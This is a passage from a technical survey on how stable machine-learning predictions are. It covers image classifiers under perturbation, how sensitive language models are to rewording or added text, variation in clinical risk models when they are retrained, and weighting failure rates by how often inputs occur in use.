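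They compared both detectors with two simpler rules, flagging images with low confidence and flagging images at random. They judged each by precision (the share of flagged images that are weak), recall (the share of weak images that get flagged) and the F1 score, which combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

The table gives the average F1 over the nine models.

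| Method | Cutoff 0.75 | Cutoff 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature detector | 76.9% | 61.1% |
| Sampling detector | 96.5% | 72.9% |
| Low confidence | 25.7% | 15.0% |
| Random choice | 46.8% | 18.1% |

The sampling detector's 96.5% is less impressive than it looks, because the detector applies the same rotations and shifts that define which images are weak. It estimates almost the same quantity from a smaller sample. With ten classes, an index of 0.60 means that the most common class has between 72% and 77% of the versions. If that class is the right one, its share is the neighbour accuracy, so near the cutoff of 0.75 the index gives that accuracy almost exactly. An index of 0.50 fits any share from 50% to 70%, which helps to explain why the detector does worse at the lower cutoff.

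The result shows that 15 samples are enough, and Zhong and colleagues report a running time of about half a millisecond per image. But the result doesn't show that the detector can predict failures from other causes, such as blur or poor light. The detector also labels an image as strong if the model makes the same mistake on every version of it.

The feature detector's 76.9% is better evidence of prediction because the detector classifies new images without altering them. Users can also trade precision for recall by training it on more weak images. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet and a cutoff of 0.50, this raised recall from 52% to 70% and lowered precision from 66% to 54%.

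Low confidence was a precise indicator of weak images but missed most of them. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, 86% of the images flagged for low confidence were weak, but low confidence identified only 24% of all weak images. The network classified many of the other weak images correctly and confidently. This agrees with the earlier argument that confidence does not measure the slope of the prediction surface.

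The F1 scores nevertheless make confidence look like a worse signal than it is. Random choice scores higher in the table only because it flagged as many images as the feature detector did. For the ResNet on Fashion-MNIST, random choice flagged 6,907 images, while the confidence rule flagged 439, of which 428 were weak. Raising the confidence cutoff would have flagged more images and found more weak ones. A fair comparison would have each method flag the same number of images.

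### Rain and fog on a simulated road

Zhong and colleagues also tested the feature detector on three models that steer a simulated car from camera images. They added heavy rain to half of the altered versions and fog to the other half. A steering angle counted as correct if its error was at most three times the model's mean squared error on clear images. The table uses a neighbour accuracy cutoff of 0.75, and all columns except the last two come from the published counts.

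| Steering model | Weak images | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 17% | 50% | 36% | 42% | 15% |
| DAVE-2 | 23% | 68% | 45% | 54% | 19% |
| Epoch | 59% | 80% | 78% | 79% | 59% |

The average F1 is 58.2%, well below the 76.9% for classifying images. The detector did best on Epoch, where most images were weak and random choice scored 59%. On Chauffeur, half of its alarms were false and it missed almost two thirds of the weak images, too many errors for a safety system to rely on it. The shares of weak images don't show which model steers best in bad weather, because a model with smaller errors on clear images had to meet a stricter tolerance.

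The sampling detector does not work for this task because predicted angles are continuous. Two of them almost never match exactly, so the Simpson index would be about the same for every image. Prediction volatility still works because it measures how far the angles move.

### Frogs, aeroplanes and pullovers

Han and colleagues applied random noise to every pixel, rather than a specific change such as rotation or fog. They used their estimators of flip probability in two case studies.

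The first case study compared the classes within each dataset. A ResNet was much more stable on frogs than on aeroplanes, and a network trained on Fashion-MNIST was much less stable on pullovers than on sandals. Each class serves as a ready-made region for the earlier diagnosis, so an analyst can check it without fitting a tree. The comparison does not explain the differences between classes. Some of the instability on pullovers may be unavoidable, because a pullover looks much like a coat or a shirt in a grey picture 28 pixels wide.

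In the second case study, Han and colleagues tested whether the scores pick out a recognisable kind of image. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, they took the 25 most stable and the 25 least stable images, 500 in all. They trained a small network on 90% of these images to tell the two groups apart, and it classified 92% of the remaining images correctly. When they chose the groups by the model's confidence instead, an identical network classified only 58% correctly.

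The test sets had 50 images, so 92% means 46 right answers and 58% means 29. Random guessing would get 29 or more right about one time in six. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the test sets had 500 images and the figures were 74% and 55%. That gap is smaller but less likely to be due to chance. It may be smaller because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so the two groups of 25 cover half of each class and include many images with middling scores, while on CIFAR-10 they cover only the most extreme 5%.

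The stable images tended to be bright, with an object that stood out from its background. The unstable ones had neutral colours and little contrast. Noise would hide a grey bird against a grey sky, and a person might also find the noisy picture harder to recognise.

The 92% therefore shows that the two groups look different, but not that the scores predict real failures. Sorting the same photographs by brightness would also produce two groups that a network could easily separate, even if brightness had nothing to do with errors. Han and colleagues expected stability to correlate with accuracy, but report that in practice it did not. They present the scores as a way to find typical and untypical examples of a class, and the experiment supports that use.

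### Steep gradients and wrong answers

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, tested the link with errors by comparing how steep the prediction surface was at individual test images with the model's loss on the same images. They measured steepness by the size (Frobenius norm) of the Jacobian, a table with the slope of every class probability along every input. When every input gets the same tiny amount of independent noise, this norm is proportional to volatility, extended to several classes.

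The plots for each dataset show 1,000 test images for each of five networks that fitted the training data perfectly or almost perfectly. The images with the largest gradients were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had gradients many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images.

The mathematics in the paper's appendix explains these tiny gradients. A network first calculates a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose the logits are about equally steep everywhere. If $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, the slope of $p$ is then roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, as in logistic regression, while the loss is $-\log p$:

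| Probability of the correct class | Loss | $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.2500 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.0099 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.0001 |

As the loss rises, the gradient first grows and then shrinks. With two classes, a network that is 99.99% sure of the wrong answer has a gradient about a hundredth as large as one that is 99% sure of the right answer. A small gradient is therefore no reason to trust a prediction, even though a large one is a reason to doubt it. Confident mistakes belong in the low-volatility, high-error cell of the earlier table, and small perturbations of the image will not reveal them, however many are tried.

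If the logits were equally steep everywhere, the gradient would add nothing to the predicted probabilities, as with logistic regression. One might therefore measure sensitivity in the logits, before softmax flattens it. Novak and colleagues tried this and report that it predicted test performance less well, but they give no figures. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran, 2020) reports the opposite for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The correlation between a network's average sensitivity to noise and its test loss was 0.65 before softmax and 0.38 after it.

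The two studies used different networks and different measures of performance, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a constant greater than 1 would raise both its sensitivity before softmax and its loss on confident mistakes, which may explain part of the higher correlation. Both results compare whole networks, so neither shows which measure works better for single images. Novak and colleagues used only fully connected networks, a simple design that wasn't standard for images even in 2018.

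### Perturbing a prompt

Researchers change a prompt by rewording the instructions, changing the layout, or renaming or reordering the answer options. They cannot add 2% noise to it because a prompt has no standard deviation. Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get two different answers. A study that compares an original prompt with a reworded one should also run the original twice and count how many more answers change after rewording than between the two original runs.

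Early studies mostly compared averages and found very large effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that Cao and colleagues found in 2024 that the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat were 45.48 points apart, with the worst scoring 9.38%. The gap between extremes grows with the number of prompts tried, so it is a poor measure of the effect of a typical rewording.

Later work traced much of this kind of variation to the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the answers twice, first with the usual rigid rules, such as looking for an answer in a fixed format, and then with a language model that judged whether the answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25%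 to 90% under the rigid rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point with the judge, because the model had often given the right answer in a form that did not fit the rules.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may come more from how models are evaluated than from the models themselves. This is convincing for average accuracy, but their check on single questions points to considerable instability. In this check, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The table gives the share of questions that the model got right under every template or wrong under every template.

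| Benchmark | Model | Same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH (competition problems) | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Gemma-2 | 52% |
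| All six | | 73% |

The paper cites the 73% as evidence that templates hardly matter, but for the other 27% of questions, the template could determine whether the user got a right answer. The true share of unstable answers may be higher, because a switch from one wrong answer to another counts as the same result. The SimpleQA figure may not reflect knowledge, since a model that is always wrong is perfectly consistent.

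### Five answers lost and five gained

Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) measured that variation by giving 41 model versions 60 reasoning questions in four forms: the original, an exact repeat, one with new option labels and one with the options in a new order.

OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 39 of the 50 questions with objective answers before the labels changed and 39 after, but 11 of its answers were different. Five went from right to wrong, five went from wrong to right, and one wrong answer replaced another. The exact repeat changed four answers, so the new labels caused about seven additional changes, or 14 per 100 questions. Satla and Nagaraj picked this example after seeing the results, so it is a clear case but may not be typical.

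Their averages over all the models are more informative. The table gives the number of changes per 100 questions beyond those from exact repetition. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and zero is the least random setting.

| Models | Versions | New labels | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group, temperature zero | 18 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Second group, temperature zero | 10 | 11.8 | 16.6 |
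| Temperature not specified | 13 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The presentation clearly mattered for 28 versions, but for the other 13 it added almost no variation beyond that from repeating the same prompt. An excess near zero may mean that the answers were steady throughout, or that they varied just as much when the prompt stayed the same. The groups contain different models, so the table does not show that the temperature setting caused the difference.

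Repeating a prompt doesn't test whether a model's output is stable when the prompt is reworded. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked language models to pick the top 20 genes from a fixed table of experimental results. Two similarly worded prompts produced lists that overlapped almost completely for some models and hardly at all for others, even where each prompt gave very similar lists every time it was run. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the difference between lists may have been a justified response to the instructions.

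### A score for each question

Several recent studies give every question its own score. *RoParQ* (2025) calculates the standard deviation of a model's accuracy over paraphrases of a question and averages the results over the dataset. If a model answers each paraphrase once and is right in a share $a$ of them, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{a(1-a)}.$$

A question that a model gets right in 9 of 12 wordings scores 0.43. This score is closely related to volatility, but it measures the spread around the mean because no wording counts as the original. The score contains less information than neighbour accuracy, since a model that is always right and one that is always wrong both score zero.

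PromptSensiScore, from a framework called ProSA, instead measures how much a model's responses to one question differ between equivalent prompts. According to *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), its developers found that larger models were more stable, that adding worked examples to the prompt could help, and that a model's confidence correlated with its stability.

All these scores depend on the output, which can stay the same while the computation behind it changes. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) gives an example where writing "ANSWER" instead of "Answer" left a correct answer unchanged but substantially altered how the parts of the input combined to produce it. This might be an early sign of trouble, but it is not instability in the sense used here, because the prediction did not change.

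### Ten thousand tokens of nonsense

The most detailed scores for single questions come from an experiment that added text instead of rewording the question. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put random letter strings totaling about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before questions from four benchmarks. The strings contain no information about the question, so they should not affect the answer.

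For each question, they ran the model 20 times without the nonsense and 20 times with it, using ten different blocks of nonsense twice each. If $s_{i0}$ is the share of correct answers to question $i$ without the nonsense and $\bar s_i$ is the share with it, the change is $\Delta_i=\bar s_i-s_{i0}$. Their instability score is the average size of this change, ignoring its sign:

$$\text{instability}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|.$$

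They also report the average loss among the 10% of questions with the largest losses. Chance alone makes both measures positive, because 20 runs give only a rough estimate. For a question that the model gets right half the time, the standard error of $\Delta_i$ is about 16 points. They therefore simulated experiments in which the nonsense had no effect and subtracted the average result. The table shows four of their eight models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. The accuracies are percentages and the other columns are in percentage points.

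| Model | Accuracy without nonsense | Change in accuracy | Instability | Loss in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-5.4 was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 on the plain questions, but its accuracy fell more than twice as much on its worst 10% of questions. DeepSeek's average barely changed, although its answers to individual questions changed about as much as GPT-5.4's. Overall, the 10% of questions that improved most and the 10% that declined most accounted for 88.3% of the total absolute change, although selecting the largest changes also selects the largest chance fluctuations.

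When GPT-5.4 got worse on MMLU-Pro questions, its new mistakes were mostly calculation errors. Random web pages and unrelated earlier questions also made its answers unstable, as nonsense text did. Instability tended to grow with the length of the added text. Longer reasoning reduced it somewhat. The main tests ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the many people who use these models with more reasoning would probably see smaller effects.

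### Which prompts are unstable

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) studied Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges which of two answers to a prompt is better. The study changed the judge's instructions in seven ways. The verdict stayed the same under all seven for 162 prompts and changed under all seven for 30. Verdicts changed most often where the judge had originally seen little difference between the two answers. Most changes were into or out of a tie, and the judge reversed its preference for only 2.9–8.5% of prompts, depending on the comparison.

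Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found a similar but weaker pattern. Results tended to change more on questions where a model was uncertain, meaning it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong without any nonsense. The rank correlation between uncertainty and change was 0.66 when they measured both on the same runs, but only 0.21 when they used separate runs, because chance variation in shared runs affects both measures. Uncertainty did not predict whether results would get better or worse. Whether the question itself was ambiguous made no difference.

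The wording of the instructions also seems to matter. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analysed 132,000 prompt variations and found that stable prompts tended to contain technical terms from the subject and explicit directions. Prompts with higher average performance were also more stable, partly because scores between 0 and 1 can vary less when their average is close to 1. If a prompt's variants average 0.95, their standard deviation cannot exceed 0.22, whereas an average of 0.50 allows up to 0.50. The study describes features that stable prompts share, so adding technical terms to an unstable prompt may not stabilise it.

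Zhong and colleagues found some evidence that the same images are unstable for different networks, in which case one list of unstable images could serve every model. Between any two of their networks, neighbour accuracy differed by less than 0.2 for 60% of CIFAR-10 images, 76% of Fashion-MNIST images and 81% of SVHN images. They conclude that robustness seems to be a property of the image. But the agreement includes easy images that every network always gets right, and the difference was 0.2 or more for the other 40% of CIFAR-10 images.

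For language models, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found almost no agreement. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes on the same questions averaged 0.00. The overlap between their lists of most damaged questions was 0.09, on a scale where identical lists score 1 and random ones about 0.05. But both measures depend on the direction of the changes, so questions that are unstable for every model would also produce a correlation near zero if results on them improved for half the models and worsened for the other half. Comparing the sizes of the changes without their signs would show whether some questions are unstable for all models. Until someone does that, a list of fragile questions from one language model is a poor guide to another, and anyone who needs such a list has to test the model they use.

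## Whether instability persists when the model is retrained

A volatility score describes one trained model. If an unstable region disappears when the bank retrains the model, it was caused by chance in one training run. If it keeps reappearing, it comes from the data, the type of model or the real relation between inputs and outcome.

To find out whether an observation's instability persists, an analyst trains the same kind of model many times and compares the results for each observation. The analyst can keep the training data fixed and change only the random seed, which determines a neural network's starting weights and the order in which it processes the data. This isolates the effect of chance in training. Alternatively, the analyst can draw a new training sample each time to see how much the predictions depend on which cases happened to be in the data.

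### Stable in one sense and not the other

Smooth models can disagree about an applicant, as the earlier lending example showed, and models that agree can all be steep. Suppose a lender again declines anyone above 0.20 and trains five models with different seeds:

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the five models | 0.14, 0.17, 0.21, 0.24, 0.26 | 0.12, 0.12, 0.13, 0.12, 0.11 |
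| Predictions if the bill is slightly larger | 0.14, 0.17, 0.21, 0.24, 0.26 | 0.30, 0.31, 0.30, 0.29, 0.30 |

Each of the five models' predictions barely change around applicant A, so A's volatility is near zero, but three of the models decline A and two accept. All five accept B, but a slightly larger bill would reverse each model's decision. Perturbing the inputs of one model would reveal B's instability and miss A's, while retraining would do the opposite.

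### Patients whose risk depends on the run

*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) uses two measures of stability under retraining. The prediction interval width is the width of the range covered by the middle 95% of a person's predictions across runs. The decision flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that disagree about the decision. For applicant A, six of the ten pairs disagree, so the rate is 0.6. With many runs, the rate is about $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of runs that decline the applicant, so it cannot go much above 0.5. A rate of 0.32 then means that one run in five gives the opposite decision from the rest.

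They trained each model 100 times, on either 500 or 5,000 cases, and tested it on the same 10,000 people. In their simulated data, five variables describe each person, three of them affect the outcome, and the true risk is known. The table gives the average interval width for people with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, just below the decision threshold of 0.53.

| Model (number of parameters) | New data, 500 cases | New data, 5,000 cases | New seed only, 500 cases | New seed only, 5,000 cases |
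|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, deterministic fitting (6) | 0.260 | 0.081 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, random batches (6) | 0.240 | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.105 |
| Logistic regression, polynomial terms (21) | 0.407 | 0.130 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer (281) | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.107 | 0.069 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers (33,841) | 0.491 | 0.154 | 0.137 | 0.093 |

With 500 cases, the larger network's predictions for one of these people typically spanned almost 50 percentage points. Overall performance did not reveal the variation between seeds. On a fixed training set of 5,000 cases, all five models had a log-loss between 0.517 and 0.520, with a standard deviation across seeds of at most 0.001.

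Miller and Blume's table shows less variation from seeds than from new data, although they describe the two as "comparable" in their abstract. For the larger network, the width from changing only the seed was 28% of the width from new data when there were 500 cases, and 60% when there were 5,000. Ten times as much data cut the width from new data by a factor of 3.2, about the square root of ten, as statistical theory would suggest, but cut the width from seeds by only a third.

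They attribute the instability mainly to flexible models with many parameters. The table only partly supports this. With 5,000 cases, a six-parameter logistic regression fitted on random batches varied more between seeds than a network with 33,841 parameters. Logistic regression has a single best solution, so this variation must arise because the fitting routine stops before reaching it. The simulation also favours logistic regression, because a logistic regression generated the data.

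Their second dataset, GUSTO-I, comes from a trial of heart attack treatments in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. The neural network's predictions again varied more than those of logistic regression. Much of the variation affected patients far above the 7% decision threshold, so it changed their estimated risk but not their classification. Both models were 92–93% accurate, no better than predicting that everyone survives. The models' similar log-losses, 0.21 to 0.23, are better evidence that they performed equally well.

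### Bootstrap studies of clinical models

Outside simulations, researchers rarely have 100 separate training sets. They can instead use the bootstrap, drawing new samples of the original size from their data with replacement, so that some people appear several times and others not at all. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) recommends repeating the whole model-building process on each sample, then plotting every person's new predictions against the original one, with a 95% range. *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* stresses that each repetition must follow exactly the same steps as the original, because choices such as which variables to keep can also change with the sample.

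Two studies of children's mental health applied this method. In *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period*, a child with an original predicted risk of 0.20 had a range of 0.10 to 0.30. In *Predicting 5-year-olds mental health at birth*, a child with a predicted risk of 0.30 had a range of 0.22 to 0.41. Both studies describe their models as stable, partly because these ranges lie entirely above the threshold for high risk, 0.08. That is reasonable if the model only sorts children into two groups, but a family told the risk is 20% might react differently to 10% or 30%. The examples also leave out the children most likely to change groups, those with predicted risks near 0.08.

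### Lists of high-risk patients

When a clinic can contact only its highest-risk patients, the order of the predictions matters more than their values. Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022), in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, trained models on Stanford hospital records to predict admissions in the next 30 days, using ten seeds for each model. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two models rank all patients identically. Ignoring ties, two models order a share $(1-\tau)/2$ of all pairs of patients differently, which gives these figures:

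| Reason for admission | Admissions in the development data | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any emergency | 104,123 | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| Heart failure | 2,369 | 0.7% | 5.8% |
| Chronic lung disease | 1,228 | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Diabetes | 701 | 4.7% | 20.6% |

The network was least stable for diabetes, which had the fewest admissions to learn from. Scarce data cannot fully explain this, because the network was more stable for lung disease than for heart failure even though lung disease had half as many cases. Shorter lists of the highest-risk patients also differed more between seeds, which is a problem for clinics with little capacity.

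### Certificates that depend on the seed

Formal certificates also vary with the seed. Le and Cao (2026), in *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, trained ten networks to read handwritten digits and ten to detect frost in images of Mars. They tried to certify each network's predictions for the same 100 images per dataset, allowing up to five minutes per image.

At a radius of 0.007, the ten digit networks had certificates for an average of 54.3 of the 100 images, with a standard deviation of 28.9. The standard deviation of their accuracy was only 0.06 percentage points. A spread of 28.9 across ten networks means that the highest and lowest certificate counts differ by at least 55, so at least 55 images had a certificate under one of those two networks but not the other.

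The contrast with accuracy arises partly because Le and Cao stopped training each digit network when its test accuracy reached 99.4%, which kept the accuracies close together. Some images may also lack a certificate only because the verifier ran out of time.

In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao compare this variation with the gains reported for new methods of training certifiable networks. The largest gain in the papers they surveyed was 9.85 percentage points, and none of those papers reported confidence intervals. Le and Cao ask researchers to report them but do not recommend a number of runs. As a rough guide, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, the average over ten networks has a standard error of 9.1 points, and reducing that to 3 points would take about 93 networks.

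They also tested whether a random seed that gives good results on one set of images does so on new images. For digits, the correlation between the networks' results on two test sets was at least 0.97. For Mars frost, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, depending on the radius. Ten networks are too few to measure such a correlation well. The 95% interval around 0.31, for example, runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. Anyone who picks the best of several networks should therefore check it on images that weren't used to choose it.

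### Predicting disagreement from one model

Because training dozens of large models is expensive, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, tested whether perturbing the inputs of one model can predict disagreement among retrained ones. They fine-tuned language models on tables of data written out as sentences. Their score for an observation is

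$$S(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}f(x_i)-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}|f(x)-f(x_i)|,$$

where $f$ is the probability of the predicted class and the $x_i$ are $k$ points close to $x$ in the model's numerical representation of the text. This simplifies to

$$S(x)=f(x)-\frac2k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max\big(0,\,f(x)-f(x_i)\big),$$

so the score is the model's confidence minus twice the average drop in confidence nearby.

The score was compared with the disagreement among 40 models fine-tuned with different seeds. Using 128 training examples, the rank correlation was between 0.84 and 0.96 on five of six datasets. Confidence alone did nearly as well on one of these five but much worse on the others, with correlations as low as 0.26. On the sixth dataset, German credit applications, the correlation was 0.54 for the score and 0.57 for confidence. Computing the score took 24 minutes, including training, while training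 and running 100 models took about nine hours.

The two kinds of stability are thus related in these models, but volatility alone predicts disagreement less well than the score that includes confidence. Hamman and colleagues tested this using the mean squared change, which is the square of prediction volatility.

The paper also proves that the target model, which the fine-tuned models match on average, is unlikely to give a prediction far below the score. Under the paper's assumptions, the prediction is at least $S(x)-\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-e^{-k\epsilon^2/32}$, provided $\epsilon$ is not too small. With the 30 samples used in the experiments and $\epsilon=0.2$, this lower bound is only 4%, and raising it to 95% would take about 2,400 samples. The correlations are therefore much stronger evidence for the score than the theorem is.

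### Perturbing the learned distribution

*Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) perturbs the model instead of the input. The method applies to generative classifiers, which learn a joint probability distribution over inputs and classes and predict the most probable class for a given input. A prediction's robustness is the size of the smallest change to the learned distribution that would change the prediction. Like retraining, this addresses the concern that slightly different data would have produced a slightly different model, but it requires only one model.

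Suppose a model gives two applicants the same 80% chance of repaying. The first applicant's combination of values occurs in 10% of cases, so the joint probabilities are 0.08 for repayment and 0.02 for default. The second applicant's combination occurs in only 0.1% of cases, so they are 0.0008 and 0.0002. Now replace a share $\delta$ of the learned distribution with the most damaging alternative, in which everyone has this applicant's values and defaults. If $d$ is the difference between the two joint probabilities, the prediction changes when

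$$(1-\delta)\,d=\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta=\frac{d}{1+d}.$$

This gives 5.7% for the first applicant and 0.06% for the second. The model assigns both predictions the same confidence, but the second is based on far fewer cases. Detavernier and De Bock perturb the separate components of each model rather than the whole distribution, which makes the calculation practical for models with many variables.

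The scores were tested on 11 datasets by rejecting the least robust predictions and measuring accuracy on the rest. For generative forests, a probabilistic version of random forests, average accuracy was about 84% after rejecting 10% of predictions and just over 90% after rejecting 90%. With three uncertainty measures that also need only one model, it was about 81% after rejecting 90%. The best measure that required retraining on bootstrap samples reached 92%. For naive Bayes, a simpler classifier, the methods differed less.

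These experiments show that robust predictions tend to be correct more often. They do not test whether those predictions stay the same when the model is retrained, so the robustness score is a plausible but unproven substitute for retraining.

### A simple persistence test

An analyst can test whether volatility itself persists by computing every observation's volatility under two retrained models and comparing the most volatile tenth from each. If the two rankings were unrelated, these groups would share about 10% of their observations by chance. With 1,000 observations, each group contains 100, and the expected overlap is about 10, with a standard deviation of 2.8. An overlap of 16 or more would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

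Two models' lists can overlap more than expected by chance even if neither model has a fault. Two logistic regressions, for example, will produce similar lists because both are most volatile at predicted probabilities near 0.5. A stricter benchmark shuffles the volatility scores only among observations with similar predictions. If the overlap exceeds that benchmark, the models share steep regions that their predictions alone do not explain.

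The overlap between retrained models can also understate persistence, because each score depends on a limited number of random perturbations. Scoring the same model twice with fresh perturbations shows how much this randomness lowers the overlap. If the two resulting lists share only 60 of 100 observations, an overlap of 55 between retrained models is strong evidence that instability persists.

Regions are easier to test than individual observations because averaging removes much of this noise. The region that the diagnostic tree found earlier has 8% of the customers and 44% of the model's total volatility. In a retrained model, an ordinary region of that size would have about 8% of the volatility. If the share for the tree's region is close to 40% in nearly all of 20 retrained models, the region persists, but if it is usually around 9%, the original result was an accident of one training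 run. The original model should not count towards the result because the tree chose the region for its high volatility in that model.

### Choosing a repair

Running the test with new seeds and again with new training samples helps to identify the cause:

| Where the region is volatile | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| In only a few of the runs with new seeds | Chance in training | Average several models or use a more reliable fitting routine |
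| With most seeds, but only for some training samples | Accidents of the sample | Collect more data in the region |
| With most seeds and most samples | A real transition, or a fault of the model type | Compare with actual outcomes, and change the model if the response is wrong |

Averaging works when the models' faults occur in different places. Suppose each of ten boosted-tree models has a false jump of 0.2 at a different bill amount. Their average has ten jumps of 0.02, which are much less likely to reverse a decision. If all ten models jump at the same bill amount, the average still jumps by 0.2 there.

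Averaging also makes predictions more stable under retraining. When Lopez-Martinez and colleagues averaged several networks that predicted emergency admissions, the share of patient pairs ranked differently fell from 3.4% to 1.0%, below the 1.8% for logistic regression. But averaging over seeds cannot remove variation that comes from the training data. If $V_{\text{data}}$ and $V_{\text{seed}}$ are the variances from the two sources, the average of $M$ models trained on the same data has variance

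$$V_{\text{data}}+\frac{V_{\text{seed}}}{M}.$$

Miller and Blume's results allow a rough estimate of how much averaging would help their larger network, assuming that the runs with new data also used new seeds and that interval widths are proportional to standard deviations. With 500 cases, averaging ten networks would reduce the interval width only from 0.49 to 0.47, whereas training one network on 5,000 cases reduced it to 0.15. Averaging ten networks trained on 5,000 cases would reduce it to about 0.13. But more data may not stabilize every model. *Empirical Evidence of the Hidden Costs of Overparameterization* reports that instability can persist in very flexible models as the training sample grows, while simpler models stabilize faster.

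Small ensembles can still give different predictions for people close to the threshold. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) therefore scores each case by combining an ensemble's margin with its members' sensitivity to small input changes, and sends low-scoring cases to a person. This left substantially fewer wrong predictions unreviewed than auditing a single model did, but required moderately more reviews. It can't catch every error, because all the models may make the same wrong prediction.

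Changing the model can be an easy way to reduce variation between retrained versions. In Miller and Blume's simulation, a deterministic fitting routine removed all of the logistic regression's variation between seeds. The effect of simplifying a network is less predictable. When Le and Cao removed 70% of the connections in the convolutional layers of their Mars networks and retrained them, the number of certificates varied less between networks at all six radii they tested, and accuracy stayed about the same. For the digit networks at a radius of 0.007, the same change reduced the average number of certificates from 54.3 to 33.6 and hardly reduced the variation.

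## Estimating failure rates and monitoring models in use

The harm an unstable region does depends on how often the model receives inputs from it. Software engineers have long weighed faults by how often they cause failures. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that causes a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, compared with 0.2 for removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

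The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs a model receives in use. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines it with local robustness to estimate the probability that a classifier misclassifies its next input.

### Adding up the cells

Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into small cells.
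2. Draw random inputs in each cell $i$ and find the share $\lambda_i$ that the model misclassifies.
3. Estimate the probability $Op_i$ that the next input in use falls in that cell.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the results: $\lambda=\sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i$.

Suppose there are three cells with error rates of 0.20, 0.01 and 0, and 60%, 30% and 10% of inputs fall in them. The model's failure rate is

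$$0.6\times0.20+0.3\times0.01+0.1\times0=0.123.$$

The unweighted mean of the three rates is only 0.07, because it weights all cells equally even though the worst cell gets the most use. If the shares of use shift to 10%, 30% and 60%, the failure rate drops to 0.023 with the same model.

Like neighbour accuracy, step 2 compares predictions with the true class, not with the original prediction.

For step 3, Zhao and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which puts a small bell-shaped bump on each past input and adds up the bumps. Multiplying the total's height above a cell by the cell's size approximates the probability of an input landing there. The method requires past inputs but not their true classes.

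### Results beside test error

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three artificial datasets of points in a square and on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. In the main artificial example, they divided the square into 62,500 cells.

| Data | Test error | Unweighted mean over cells | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 0.018 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
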